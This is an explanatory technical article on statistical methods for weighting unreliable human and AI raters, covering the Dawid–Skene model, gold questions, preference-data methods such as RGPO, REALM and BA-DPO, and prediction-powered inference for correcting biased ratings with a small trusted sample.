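Weighting raters by age or country treats everyone within a group alike, although one person may check an answer carefully while another clicks at random. On factual questions, the developer should give the careful rater more influence. Developers could easily identify careful raters if they had a trusted label for every item, but then they wouldn't need raters. Statisticians have therefore developed ways to estimate raters' accuracy with few or no trusted labels.

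### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which showed how to estimate each observer's error rate in patient records when nobody knows the true entry.

Their model assumes that every item has one true label t, which nobody sees. Each label has a frequency π_t, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. Each rater j has an *error table* C_j, whose entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that the rater gives label k when the truth is t. With the labels "correct" and "wrong", the table's four entries can distinguish a lenient rater, who approves too many wrong answers, from a careless one, who makes both kinds of mistake.

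A developer who knew the true labels could read off the error tables by counting, and one who knew the tables could infer the labels. Since the developer knows neither, the method alternates between them:

1. Guess the labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Use the current labels to estimate the frequencies π_t and every rater's error table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each label is for each item.
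4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is t is proportional to

π_t · C_1(t, k_1) · C_2(t, k_2) · …,

where k_j is the label that rater j gave. Suppose correct and wrong answers are equally common, and the current tables give three raters accuracies of 90, 80 and 60 percent, whatever the truth. The first rater rejects an answer and the other two approve it. These votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072 if the answer is wrong and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048 if it is correct. The answer is therefore wrong with a probability of 0.072/0.120, or 60 percent, and the most accurate rater has outvoted the other two. In the next round of step 2, this answer counts as 0.6 of a wrong answer and 0.4 of a correct one.

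Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation (EM), and Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure". No round makes the observed votes less probable, but the process can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) trained a classifier while estimating the raters' reliability. The classifier predicts the label from the item itself, and its prediction replaces the fixed frequency π_t. An answer that resembles others already judged wrong then starts with a higher probability of being wrong, before anyone rates it. The method did better than majority voting in the paper's experiments.

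### What agreement reveals

These methods can do without trusted labels because accurate raters agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. In the simplest case there are two labels, and rater j is right with probability p_j whatever the truth. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

P(agree) = p_1 · p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2),

which rearranges to

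2 · P(agree) − 1 = (2p_1 − 1)(2p_2 − 1).

Call the left-hand side c_12. Three raters give three such equations, and solving them for the first rater gives

(2p_1 − 1)² = c_12 · c_13 / c_23.

If three raters have accuracies of 90, 80 and 60 percent, raters 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of items, raters 1 and 3 on 58 percent, and raters 2 and 3 on 56 percent. The corresponding values of c are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The formula gives 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64, and the square root is 0.8, so p_1 is 0.9, the first rater's actual accuracy.

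The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the first rater right only 10 percent of the time. A pool of good raters and a pool that is wrong as often as the first is right would have the same agreement rates, so the developer has to assume that raters generally do better than chance. The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that each item has a single true label and that a rater's error table is the same for every item. The independence assumption causes the most trouble because it requires that, given the true label, one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely.

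Differences in item difficulty are enough to make raters' errors correlated. Suppose raters are right on 95 percent of easy items and 55 percent of hard ones, and half the items are hard. Their average accuracy is 75 percent, so if their errors were independent, two raters would both be wrong on 6.3 percent of items. They are both wrong on 10.3 percent, because their mistakes cluster on the hard items. A later model, GLAD, gives each item a difficulty and each rater a single ability. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that GLAD assumes a rater's errors are symmetric, so it cannot represent leniency. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) combines item difficulty with separate accuracy rates for positive and negative items.

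### Two raters who share a mistake

Shared bias does more damage than difficulty, because it can make the worst raters look like the best. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe check 100 chatbot answers. Ana and Ben recognise clumsy mistakes but approve every wrong answer that is fluently written. Chloe checks the facts and misjudges one answer in ten.

| | Correct | Wrong and clumsy | Wrong but fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
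| Number of answers | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Ana approves | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Ben approves | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Chloe approves | 36 | 2 | 4 |

Ana and Ben each judge 60 answers correctly, and Chloe judges 90 correctly. But Ana and Ben always agree with each other, while Chloe agrees with them on only 58 answers, so c is 1 for Ana and Ben and 0.16 for Chloe with either of them. The formula above gives Ana and Ben an accuracy of 100 percent and Chloe 58 percent.

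The full model with error tables fails in the same way. It treats Ana and Ben's shared vote as the truth, so 80 answers count as correct, and Chloe appears to reject half of these at random. This solution reproduces the frequency of every combination of votes exactly, so no other solution can fit better. The true error tables fit much worse, because if Ana and Ben made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 27 of the 100 answers, and they never disagree.

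AI judges are particularly likely to behave like Ana and Ben. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that they have training data and model families in common, so their errors need not be independent as Dawid and Skene assumed. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, a standard approximation is that their votes are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Nine judges are worth only two, the figure in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), when ρ is about 0.44.

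One remedy is to model the dependence, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does by adding terms for judges that tend to vote alike for reasons other than the truth. Such a model could count Ana and Ben as one voter, but that leaves a tie, and the votes alone do not show which side is right. *JABER* (2026) jointly estimates whether the current label is correct and whether the judges share a persistent bias, and it updates both estimates as new judgements arrive. Determining which side is right still takes information from outside the group that shares the bias.

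### Gold questions

This information usually comes from gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed into a rater's work. If the gold questions are a fair sample of the 100 answers above, Ana and Ben will score about 60 percent on them and Chloe about 90 percent.

The developer can then weight the votes. If errors are independent and both labels are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is the log-odds,

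ln(p / (1 − p)).

An accuracy of 0.6 gives a weight of ln 1.5, about 0.41, and an accuracy of 0.9 gives ln 9, about 2.20. When Ana and Ben approve an answer that Chloe rejects, the total is 0.81 for approval and 2.20 against. This reverses the majority's verdict and gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent probability, that the answer is wrong. In the table, Chloe is right about 36 of the 40 such answers, or 90 percent. The formula's estimate is too low partly because it counts Ana and Ben's shared opinion twice.

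Accuracy estimates are rough when there are few gold questions. With 20 questions, the standard error for a rater whose true accuracy is 60 percent is 11 points. That rater could easily score 50 or 70 percent, but a score of 50 percent gives a weight of 0 and a score of 70 percent gives a weight of 0.85. A rater who gets all 20 right would have infinite weight. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every rater's record reduces that weight to ln 21, about 3.0.

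The gold questions also have to include items that mislead the raters. Developers may prefer clear cases because nobody will dispute the answers. But if the gold questions contained only correct answers and clumsy wrong ones, Ana and Ben would score 100 percent and Chloe 90, and the weights would again favour the wrong people.

Adding a few gold questions to the Dawid–Skene model as items with known labels does not solve the problem either. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are gold questions, with the same mix of answers as before. The model still treats Ana and Ben as reliable on the other 980, which outweigh the 20. It would estimate that Ana rejects 96 percent of wrong answers, when she really rejects a third. It is safer to estimate the error tables from the gold questions alone and then apply them to everything else.

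### A field experiment on rare events

Platforms often tell raters whether they answered a gold question correctly, so the choice of gold questions can change how people judge. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied this with microscope images of white blood cells, some of them cancerous "blast" cells. Most people tend to overlook rare things. In an earlier laboratory experiment that the paper reanalysed, students missed 51 percent of the blasts when only one image in ten showed one. Because votes on blasts were wrong more often than right, the majority vote of seven students missed more blasts than a single student did.

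The field experiment had 290 participants on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. One image in three was a gold question, which came with feedback and counted towards the prizes. Epping and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four conditions, which varied whether 20 or 50 percent of the gold images showed blasts and whether participants answered yes or no or gave a probability. In every condition, 20 percent of the ordinary images showed blasts. The researchers averaged nine people's answers to get a crowd label for each image.

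Balanced gold questions led to fewer misses and more false alarms, for individuals and the crowd. They seem to have made people more willing to report a blast, which is useful when a miss is worse than a false alarm. Asking for probabilities also helped the crowd when blasts were rare among the gold questions. Its pooled yes-or-no answers missed 28 percent of blasts, and its pooled probabilities missed far fewer. Individuals missed blasts about equally often with either kind of answer. But a person who leans towards "no" can still record a 40 percent chance, and averaging preserves that information.

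The researchers then tried to correct the probabilities with the formula

log-odds(new) = a · log-odds(old) + b,

where a stretches or compresses the answers and b shifts them all up or down. They first fitted a and b for each person, using that person's answers to the gold questions. With 20 percent blasts among the gold images, this made things worse: the individual miss rate rose from between 35 and 40 percent to about 60 percent, while false alarms fell to about 3 percent. A participant who completed the minimum of 200 images had seen about 67 gold questions, only 13 or so of them blasts, which is little evidence for a personal correction.

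Next they averaged the corrected answers and applied the formula again, fitting a and b to the crowd's averages on the gold questions. The averages had been much too low. Of the images that the crowd rated between 29 and 43 percent likely to show a blast, about three-quarters did. After this second correction the crowd missed about 9 percent of blasts, the lowest rate of any method in that condition, with false alarms at about 3 percent. Some of the improvement only reversed the harm from the first correction, which had left the crowd missing about 55 percent. The experiment did not test correcting the crowd's average of the original probabilities, so it is unclear whether correcting individual answers first helped. Image classifiers that Epping and colleagues trained on the different sets of labels showed largely the same differences.

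Correcting the crowd's average works against a shared bias because the gold questions show how far the average is from the truth. This approach also suggests methods that need no model of individual raters. Epping and colleagues recommend using separate gold questions for teaching and for measurement. The teaching set can have whatever mix produces the best judgements, while the measuring set should match the real work.

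A single accuracy score can also mislead when events are rare. A rater who never reports a blast is still correct on about 80 percent of these images. The error table avoids this problem by recording misses and false alarms separately. For a participant who misses 37 percent of blasts and raises a false alarm on 12 percent of other cells, a "yes" multiplies the odds of a blast by 0.63/0.12, or about 5.3, and a "no" divides them by 0.88/0.37, or about 2.4.

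### RGPO: Dawid–Skene for preference data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid–Skene model to the comparisons used for DPO. Its method, RGPO, labels each comparison as a preference for one response, a preference for the other, or a tie. After estimating the error tables, RGPO drops the comparisons that are most probably ties, then multiplies each remaining comparison's term in the DPO loss by a weight that depends on how strongly the reliable raters agree. With four equally reliable raters, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split gets 0.59, and an even split, if it isn't dropped, gets 0.50. The weighting is therefore mild, and dropping ties probably changes the data more. On one dataset, simple voting labeled 12 percent of comparisons as ties, while RGPO labeled 29 percent as ties.

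That dataset was MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. The other was HelpSteer2, with 11,824 comparisons. Huang and colleagues trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, and measured how often the trained models beat an older GPT-4 model on automated benchmarks. RGPO raised 32 of the 36 win rates and lowered the other four. Fifteen of the increases were statistically significant. Ten of those were for SimPO, a variant of DPO that had performed very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO.

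The gains with ordinary DPO were smaller. On MultiPref, RGPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. Removing the comparisons that raters said they were least confident about instead raised it to 45.2 percent, about half the gain, without estimating anyone's reliability. RGPO had a clearer advantage on the other benchmark.

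Huang and colleagues judged RGPO by the models it produced and did not compare its inferred preferences with trusted labels. Win rates can improve because the training data contain fewer close calls, even if RGPO misjudges some raters. Most of the raters with the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref had labeled very few comparisons, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as one person, which may mix several people's habits.

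### REALM: one label per item

The Dawid–Skene model needs several votes on the same item, and developers on a small budget often collect only one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use the language model they are training as the second opinion. They assume that a rater either reports what the model would answer or guesses at random. For a question with K options, the probability that rater j gives label y is

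q_j · P_model(y) + (1 − q_j)/K,

where q_j is the rater's expertise, between 0 and 1, and P_model(y) is the model's own probability for that label. Training adjusts the model and all the values of q_j together.

In effect, each label gets a weight equal to the probability that it was not a guess, which is the first term of the formula divided by the whole. For a question with four options and a rater with an expertise of 0.8, a label to which the model assigns a probability of 90 percent gets a weight of 0.94, and one to which it assigns 5 percent gets 0.44. If the rater's expertise is 0.2, the second label gets a weight of 0.05 and has almost no effect on training.

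Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on data from real crowd workers, including a set of Wikipedia comments that some workers had marked as personal attacks. To include workers of widely varying quality, they chose the 150 who agreed most with the trusted labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, a 250-million-parameter model trained with REALM classified 92.4 percent of test comments correctly, compared with 84.7 percent after ordinary training. With all the workers' labels, REALM reached 93.5 percent, Dawid–Skene 91.6 percent and majority vote 84.9 percent.

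Across three datasets with such mixed pools, REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points. On a fourth, which came from trained raters of similar quality, it made no real difference. Rater quality in most workforces probably varies less than in the mixed pools but more than among the trained raters, so the typical gain may be smaller than 2.9 points.

In one simulation, REALM did well even though most of the labels were wrong. Ghiasvand and colleagues created three artificial raters, one that was right 90 percent of the time and two that were right 10 percent of the time. Each question was labeled by one of the three. Their largest model scored 26 percent on a test of everyday physics after ordinary training and 76 percent with REALM, although a model that learned to give the wrong answers would have matched more of the training labels. The language model had probably learned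 many of the right answers already, so its answers tended to agree with the good rater's. That prior learning would not help if the model had picked up the same misconceptions as the raters.

REALM is better at ranking raters than at measuring their accuracy. On the simulated datasets with three or more options, it estimated the good raters' expertise at between 0.81 and 0.99, close to the true value of 0.9. On the physics questions, it ranked the raters correctly but estimated expertise of only 0.28 for the same kind of rater.

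### BA-DPO: a declared bias

Neither RGPO nor REALM has a term for a bias that all raters share. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add one, provided that the developer can name the bias in advance. The developer declares an attribute, such as being long, and sets δ to 1 for responses that have it and 0 for the rest. Rater k then prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

sigmoid(r_1 − r_2 + θ_k · (δ_1 − δ_2)),

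where r is the quality of a response and θ_k is the rater's bias towards the attribute. If θ_k is 1 and the two responses are equally good, the rater chooses the one with the attribute 73 percent of the time. Training estimates the biases together with the policy. When a response wins in the direction of the rater's bias, the policy learns less from the result, and when it wins against that bias, the policy learns more.

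Ferrara and colleagues tested this with simulated raters, whose biases they knew. They added a signature to each response in an existing set, using first names that signalled a gender and a race. Four of the 60 simulated raters voted on each pair, with an average bias of about 1 towards women's names and towards names typical of Black Americans. The starting models signed with women's names about half the time. This rose to 96 or 97 percent after ordinary DPO but was between 49 and 55 percent after BA-DPO. Over both attributes and two models, BA-DPO removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift.

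The 60 raters' estimated biases correlated with their true biases at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. But a simpler version, which assumed that all raters had the same bias, trained nearly the same policy. A developer can therefore remove most of a shared bias without knowing which rater cast which vote.

The real raters in MultiPref preferred longer answers. Ordinary DPO lengthened the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase, both for that model and for a larger one. Longer answers are sometimes better, so it is unknown how much of the increase should have been removed. Ferrara and colleagues therefore checked how well the trained models' implied rewards predicted the raters' choices. After DPO, the small model's predictions were 13 points more accurate when the two responses differed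 clearly in length than when they did not, a sign that it had learned to favour length itself. BA-DPO cut this difference to 2 points or less for the small model, and from 9 points to between 3 and 5 for the larger one.

We can estimate from the votes how much the raters' biases differ, but not the overall size of a bias they share. If the quality of every response with the attribute rises by c and every rater's θ_k falls by c, the formula gives the same probabilities. So we can't tell from the votes whether long answers really are better or all the raters overrate them.

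By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the starting model, so it preserves any bias that model already had. The developer can instead set a target, such as signing with women's and men's names equally often. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a small set of judgements by people known to be unbiased could provide the target, but they did not test this. Attributes the developer does not declare stay in the trained model.

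The methods therefore require different things of the developer:

| Method | Votes per item | Rater identities | What else the developer must know or assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene and RGPO | Several | Needed | Raters generally do better than chance, and their errors are independent |
| Weights from gold questions | One or more | Needed | The true answers to questions that resemble the real work |
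| REALM | One is enough | Needed | A fixed list of possible labels, and a model whose own judgement is worth something |
| BA-DPO | One is enough | Needed only to estimate individual biases | Which attribute causes the bias, and how common it should be |

### Raters who average when they should be strict

Some shared biases come from how raters apply a rule, so there is no attribute of the response to declare. For example, a summary is usually defined as faithful only if its source supports every sentence, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that raters approve a summary when most of it is supported.

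Most datasets record only one human verdict for the whole summary, so Zhang and colleagues had five AI judges mark each sentence separately, with 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. They then took both the minimum and the mean of each judge's marks. The minimum follows the strict rule, since a single 0 makes the result 0, while the mean gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one error has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If the human raters follow the strict rule, their verdicts should correlate more strongly with the minimum than with the mean.

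In two of the four datasets, the labels correlated more strongly with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges. For the largest judge on HaluEval, one of these two datasets, the correlations were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. In the other two datasets, the correlation with the mean was higher for three of the five judges, and the gaps were often small. Simulations showed that a small gap does not rule out a large bias. In one dataset, the correlation with the mean would have been only 0.03 higher even if 60 percent of the labels had come from averaging.

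Errors by the AI judges could produce the same pattern, because one mistaken verdict is enough to change the minimum. If a judge is wrong about 10 percent of sentences, it will find a fault in 57 percent of faultless eight-sentence summaries. Zhang and colleagues derived how accurate a judge must be for the comparison to be valid, and checked the judges against manual labels for 492 sentences. All five were accurate enough. The researchers also reviewed 78 sentences that all five judges had rejected in summaries that people had approved, and found that 61 were unfaithful.

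A rater who applied the strict rule would often disagree with colleagues who average, and the Dawid–Skene model would mark that rater down, as it did Chloe. The developer can reduce the problem by asking raters about each sentence and applying the rule in software. The problem may not disappear, since Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same habit within single sentences, with people approving a sentence that contained an unsupported claim.

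### When dissent is a legitimate view

All the methods that estimate reliability reduce the influence of raters who disagree with the answer the method treats as true, including raters who disagree because their values or experience differ. Ghiasvand and colleagues cite two approaches from 2022 that preserve such disagreement. One trains a model to predict each rater's label separately. The other, "jury learning", lets the developer choose which mix of people should decide a question and predicts that group's verdict.

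The Dawid–Skene model can count a minority rater's votes against the answers that rater prefers. Suppose most raters prefer blunt answers, so the model infers that bluntness is the true preference. A person who likes gentle answers may agree with the inferred preference on only 20 percent of the comparisons. The log-odds weight for an accuracy of 0.2 is ln(0.2/0.8), about −1.39. Because the weight is negative, this person's vote for a gentle answer counts as evidence that the blunt one is better. If tone matters in only a few comparisons, the person's votes lose some weight but are not reversed. REALM cannot reverse a vote, because expertise never falls below zero, but it can ignore the person completely.

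Ghiasvand and colleagues reply that they apply their method only where a trusted answer exists, and that they want to recover this answer instead of describing the raters. This is a good defence for questions of fact, but it isn't available to Huang and colleagues, who work with preferences. They argue that the "true preference" in RGPO is a statistical summary of varied opinions, not a claim that one response is objectively correct. But this interpretation doesn't change the calculation, which still gives less weight to people whose taste differs from the majority's.

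Ferrara and colleagues accept much of the objection. They say no amount of preference data can show which part of a shared preference is bias and which is quality. In their view, this is a value judgement, and the people it affects should help make it.

Asking a rater the same question again can separate careless answers from settled ones, but it does not show whether a settled answer reflects a bias or a legitimate view. On a factual question, a trusted label can show whether a rater who keeps disagreeing with the others is right. On questions of taste, a developer can test attention with items that have a clear answer whatever the rater's preferences, such as a response in the wrong language. The developer can then give full weight to the preferences of raters who pass.

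Many real labels combine factual and subjective judgments. Huang and colleagues used ratings of "helpfulness", and a rater may call a response unhelpful because a fact is wrong or because the tone is irritating. Asking about accuracy and tone separately would let the developer estimate each rater's reliability on accuracy without penalising anyone for their preferences about tone.

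## Correcting a large biased dataset with a small trusted sample

A company that only wants an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct, can correct for biased ratings without finding out which raters are reliable. It can use a small random sample with trusted labels to estimate how far the ratings are off on average, then subtract that error from the average of all the ratings. Survey statisticians call the result a difference estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from averages to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities, using the predictions of any machine-learning model in place of the ratings. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) works the same way when users' votes replace the model's predictions.

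### Subtracting the average error

In the earlier example, a company had 10,000 answers with only a user's vote, and 500 more from the same pool that an expert had also checked. Suppose 70 percent of the 10,000 unaudited answers got an upvote, and the 500 audited ones came out like this:

| | Expert finds it correct | Expert finds it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote | 272 | 83 | 355 |
| Downvote | 18 | 127 | 145 |
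| Total | 290 | 210 | 500 |

Of the audited answers, 71 percent got an upvote and 58 percent were correct, so the upvote rate overstates accuracy by 13 points. Subtracting 13 points from the large set's 70 percent upvote rate gives a corrected accuracy estimate of 57 percent.

In general, let f be the proxy label (1 for an upvote, 0 for a downvote) and Y the trusted label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). With N unaudited and n audited answers, the PPI estimate is

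(average of f over the N unaudited answers) − (average of f − Y over the n audited answers).

This estimate is unbiased if the company picked the audited answers at random. Let p be the share of upvotes in the whole pool and θ the share of correct answers. Over repeated samples, the left-hand average has mean p and the right-hand average has mean p − θ, so their difference has mean p − (p − θ) = θ. Because p cancels, the estimate is right on average however poor the proxy is, even if users voted by tossing a coin or upvoted only the wrong answers.

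The argument relies on three facts: the company drew the trusted sample at random from the pool it wants to describe, it has a vote on every audited answer, and the experts' verdicts are right.

### Precision and the tuned version

A bad proxy makes the estimate less precise. The two averages come from different answers, so their variances add up:

Var(f)/N + Var(f − Y)/n.

For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a formula in which the variance of f − Y is the share of items on which the two labels disagree, minus the square of the average error. Here users and experts disagree on 101 of 500 answers, so the variance is 0.202 − 0.13², or about 0.185. The standard error is

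√(0.21/10,000 + 0.185/500) ≈ 0.020,

or 2.0 points. The 500 verdicts alone give √(0.58 × 0.42/500), about 2.2 points.

If the votes were unrelated to correctness, the standard error of the PPI estimate would be 3.0 points, and the company would get a more precise estimate by ignoring them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple test for cases where the audit is much smaller than the large set. The correction helps if the variance of the proxy is less than twice its covariance with the trusted label. In the example, the variance is 0.21 and twice the covariance is 0.26, so the votes pass the test by a small margin.

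Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, removed the risk of doing worse by giving the proxy a weight λ:

(average of Y over the audited answers) + λ · (average of f over the unaudited answers − average of f over the audited answers).

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain PPI estimate, and λ = 0 gives the audit alone. If the audit is random, the bracket is zero on average, so any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate. In the example, the audited answers were upvoted one percentage point more often than the others, so they are probably a little better than the rest of the pool, and the 58 percent should come down slightly. The plain correction subtracts the full point, which is too much because an upvote is only a rough sign that an answer is correct.

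The weight with the smallest variance is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)].

The covariance is the share of answers that are both upvoted and correct, minus the product of the two separate shares. Here it is 0.544 − 0.71 × 0.58, or about 0.132. Dividing it by 1.05 × 0.21 gives a weight of about 0.6. The estimate becomes 57.4 percent, with a standard error of 1.8 points.

| Method | Estimated accuracy | Standard error | Size of an audit that would be as precise |
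|---|---|---|---|
| Votes alone | 70% | 0.5 points | None, because the figure is biased |
| Expert verdicts alone | 58% | 2.2 points | 500 |
| Plain PPI | 57% | 2.0 points | About 620 |
| PPI++ | 57.4% | 1.8 points | About 750 |

The weight λ can also be negative. If users reliably upvoted wrong answers and downvoted correct ones, λ would be close to −1 and the votes would be as useful as perfectly accurate ones.

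The company has to estimate λ from the audit, which adds a little noise. PPI++ is never worse than the audit alone in large samples, but it can be in small ones. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats the audit alone only if the correlation between proxy and trusted label exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trusted labels. The threshold is 0.04 with 500 trusted labels and 0.19 with 30.

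### Why 10,000 votes add so little

The votes are worth about 250 extra expert verdicts. That is useful if a verdict costs a doctor's time, but it may seem a poor return on 10,000 votes. The reason is in the variance of the tuned estimate:

[Var(Y)/n] · [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)],

where ρ is the correlation between votes and verdicts. The first factor is the variance of the audit alone, so the votes can only shrink it by a factor that depends on ρ. Here ρ is 0.59, and its square is 0.35. Users agree with the experts on 80 percent of answers, which sounds high, but somebody who called every answer correct would agree on 58 percent.

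More votes would barely improve the estimate's precision. Even with unlimited votes, which would make n/N zero, the estimate would be as precise as an audit of about 770 answers, compared with 750 now. To halve the audit's standard error, the company would need a proxy with a correlation of about 0.89.

Scientific data sometimes come with proxies good enough to reduce the number of trusted labels needed. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted how many they needed to establish a result at the 95 percent level, with and without prediction-powered inference (PPI). For a question about protein structure, they needed 316 labels with PPI and 799 without it. For the share of galaxies with spiral arms, they needed 189 and 449. For gene expression in yeast, they needed 764 and 900, a saving of only 15 percent. In all of their tests, the interval calculated from the predictions alone missed the true value.

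### The Bayesian version

Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, replaced the variance formulas with simulation, which makes it easier to design an estimate for a particular kind of proxy. Their simplest design for yes-or-no proxies is the *chain rule estimate*. In the example, 272 of 355 upvoted answers were correct, or 76.6 percent, and so were 18 of 145 downvoted ones, or 12.4 percent. With 70 percent upvotes in the large set, the estimate is

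0.70 × 76.6 + 0.30 × 12.4 ≈ 57.4 percent.

This is poststratification with the vote as the group. To estimate the uncertainty, the computer draws a plausible value for each of the three shares from a probability distribution that fits the counts, combines them as above, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval, which here would run from about 54 to 61 percent. The chain rule estimate is nearly the same as the PPI++ estimate when the proxy is a yes-or-no answer.

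Hofer and colleagues tested the chain rule on ten question-answering systems. People had checked 300 answers from each system, and an AI judge, Gemini Pro, checked another 3,300. The 95 percent interval averaged 10.5 points wide with the human labels alone, 9.5 with plain PPI, 8.5 with the chain rule and 8.3 with PPI++. To match the precision of nearly 300 human labels, the chain rule needed 162 on average. A Bayesian version of plain PPI gave practically the same intervals as the original. Most of the improvement over plain PPI therefore comes from giving the proxy a suitable weight, which a developer can do with or without Bayesian statistics.

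The simulation approach is more useful for proxies whose bias varies. An AI judge might score good answers too low and bad answers too high, so one average correction suits neither. Hofer and colleagues sorted answers into five groups by the judge's score and corrected each group separately. For two systems that had to support their answers with a document, 300 human labels alone gave intervals of 10.8 and 11.2 points. Plain PPI reduced these to 9.9 and 9.6, and the five-group version reduced them to 8.4 and 8.0. With fewer than 100 to 150 human labels, the five-group version lost its advantage because there were too few labels in each group to estimate the judge's error there.

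Searching for the best grouping can also make confidence intervals less reliable. When Hofer and colleagues let an algorithm use the trusted labels to choose both the groups and their number, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value in only 86 to 92 percent of trials. A developer who tries many groupings should choose one using data other than those trusted labels.

Comparing two systems is often more important than scoring either. Hofer and colleagues took 59 pairs of question-answering systems in which one system was better according to the full set of available human labels. With 100 human labels, an ordinary test detected the difference in 54 percent of the pairs, and a chain rule test that also used the AI judge detected it in 76 percent. With 200 labels, the figures were 79 and 94 percent. They built these comparisons from separate ratings of each answer, so the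 gain might differ when people compare two answers directly.

### An application to search results

In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) applied PPI++ to product search at Amazon to estimate the share of the top four results that are relevant to the customer's query. An AI judge estimated the probability that each result was relevant. Divekar calculated the expected share for each query by summing over all 16 patterns of relevant and irrelevant results, which for this measure equals the average of the four probabilities.

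On a public dataset, 30 queries with human labels gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model, cost $946 and reduced the error to 3.50, about what 48 labeled queries would give on their own. A cheaper model, Claude 3 Haiku, reduced it to 3.86 for $79, equivalent to about 40 labeled queries. Divekar found that 3,000 judged queries gave almost the same standard error as 60,000, as the formula above predicts. If cost is proportional to the number of queries, judging 3,000 with Sonnet would have cost about $47.

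Divekar ranked three versions of a live search system using 100 human labels, which took experts two hours, and 8,400 AI judgements. A later experiment on customers confirmed the order, and the best version raised daily sales by about 4 percent. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, since a random ordering would be right one time in six. The AI judgements alone did not distinguish the versions. Divekar attributes this to an upward bias that affected all three similarly, but an equal bias would have cancelled out of the comparison. The AI judge probably also understated the differences between the versions, perhaps by approving nearly everything.

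### Answers that nobody voted on

The company's corrected figure of 57 percent describes only answers that received a vote. Suppose the chatbot gave about a million answers, users voted on 1 percent of them, and 70 percent of the others were correct. The accuracy of the whole output is then just under 70 percent. The company carried out the correction properly, but the PPI interval of 54 to 61 percent excludes this value because the random sample came only from answers with votes.

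If the company audits a random sample of the whole output instead, most of the audited answers will have no vote to use as a proxy. The company can treat "no vote" as another value of the proxy and estimate the share of correct answers separately for each value. Hofer and colleagues did the same when their software could not read an AI judge's reply as yes or no, treating "unknown" as a third value.

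This removes the bias but also almost all the benefit of the votes. A random audit of 500 answers would include about five with a vote. Since 99 percent of answers have the same proxy value, the votes would cut the standard error by well under 1 percent. A proxy that exists for every answer, such as an AI judge's score, is more useful. If the judge's verdicts correlate with the experts' as well as the votes did, the company gets the gain in the table above for the whole output.

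A related mistake is to have experts grade a separate set of test questions that no user has seen. No answer then has both an expert verdict and user votes, so the company cannot calculate the average error of the votes.

### Audits of flagged answers

Companies want experts to review the answers users complained about. Suppose experts check only downvoted answers and find, as in the table, that 12.4 percent of them are correct. The proxy is 0 for all of these answers, so its average error is −12.4 points. Subtracting this from 70 percent gives 82.4 percent. The correction moves the estimate further from the truth because users are too harsh on the answers they downvote and too generous to the rest, and the audit covered only the downvoted ones. The tuned version, PPI++, does no better because every audited answer has the same vote. The covariance is therefore zero, so PPI++ gives the votes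 no weight and its estimate is 12.4 percent.

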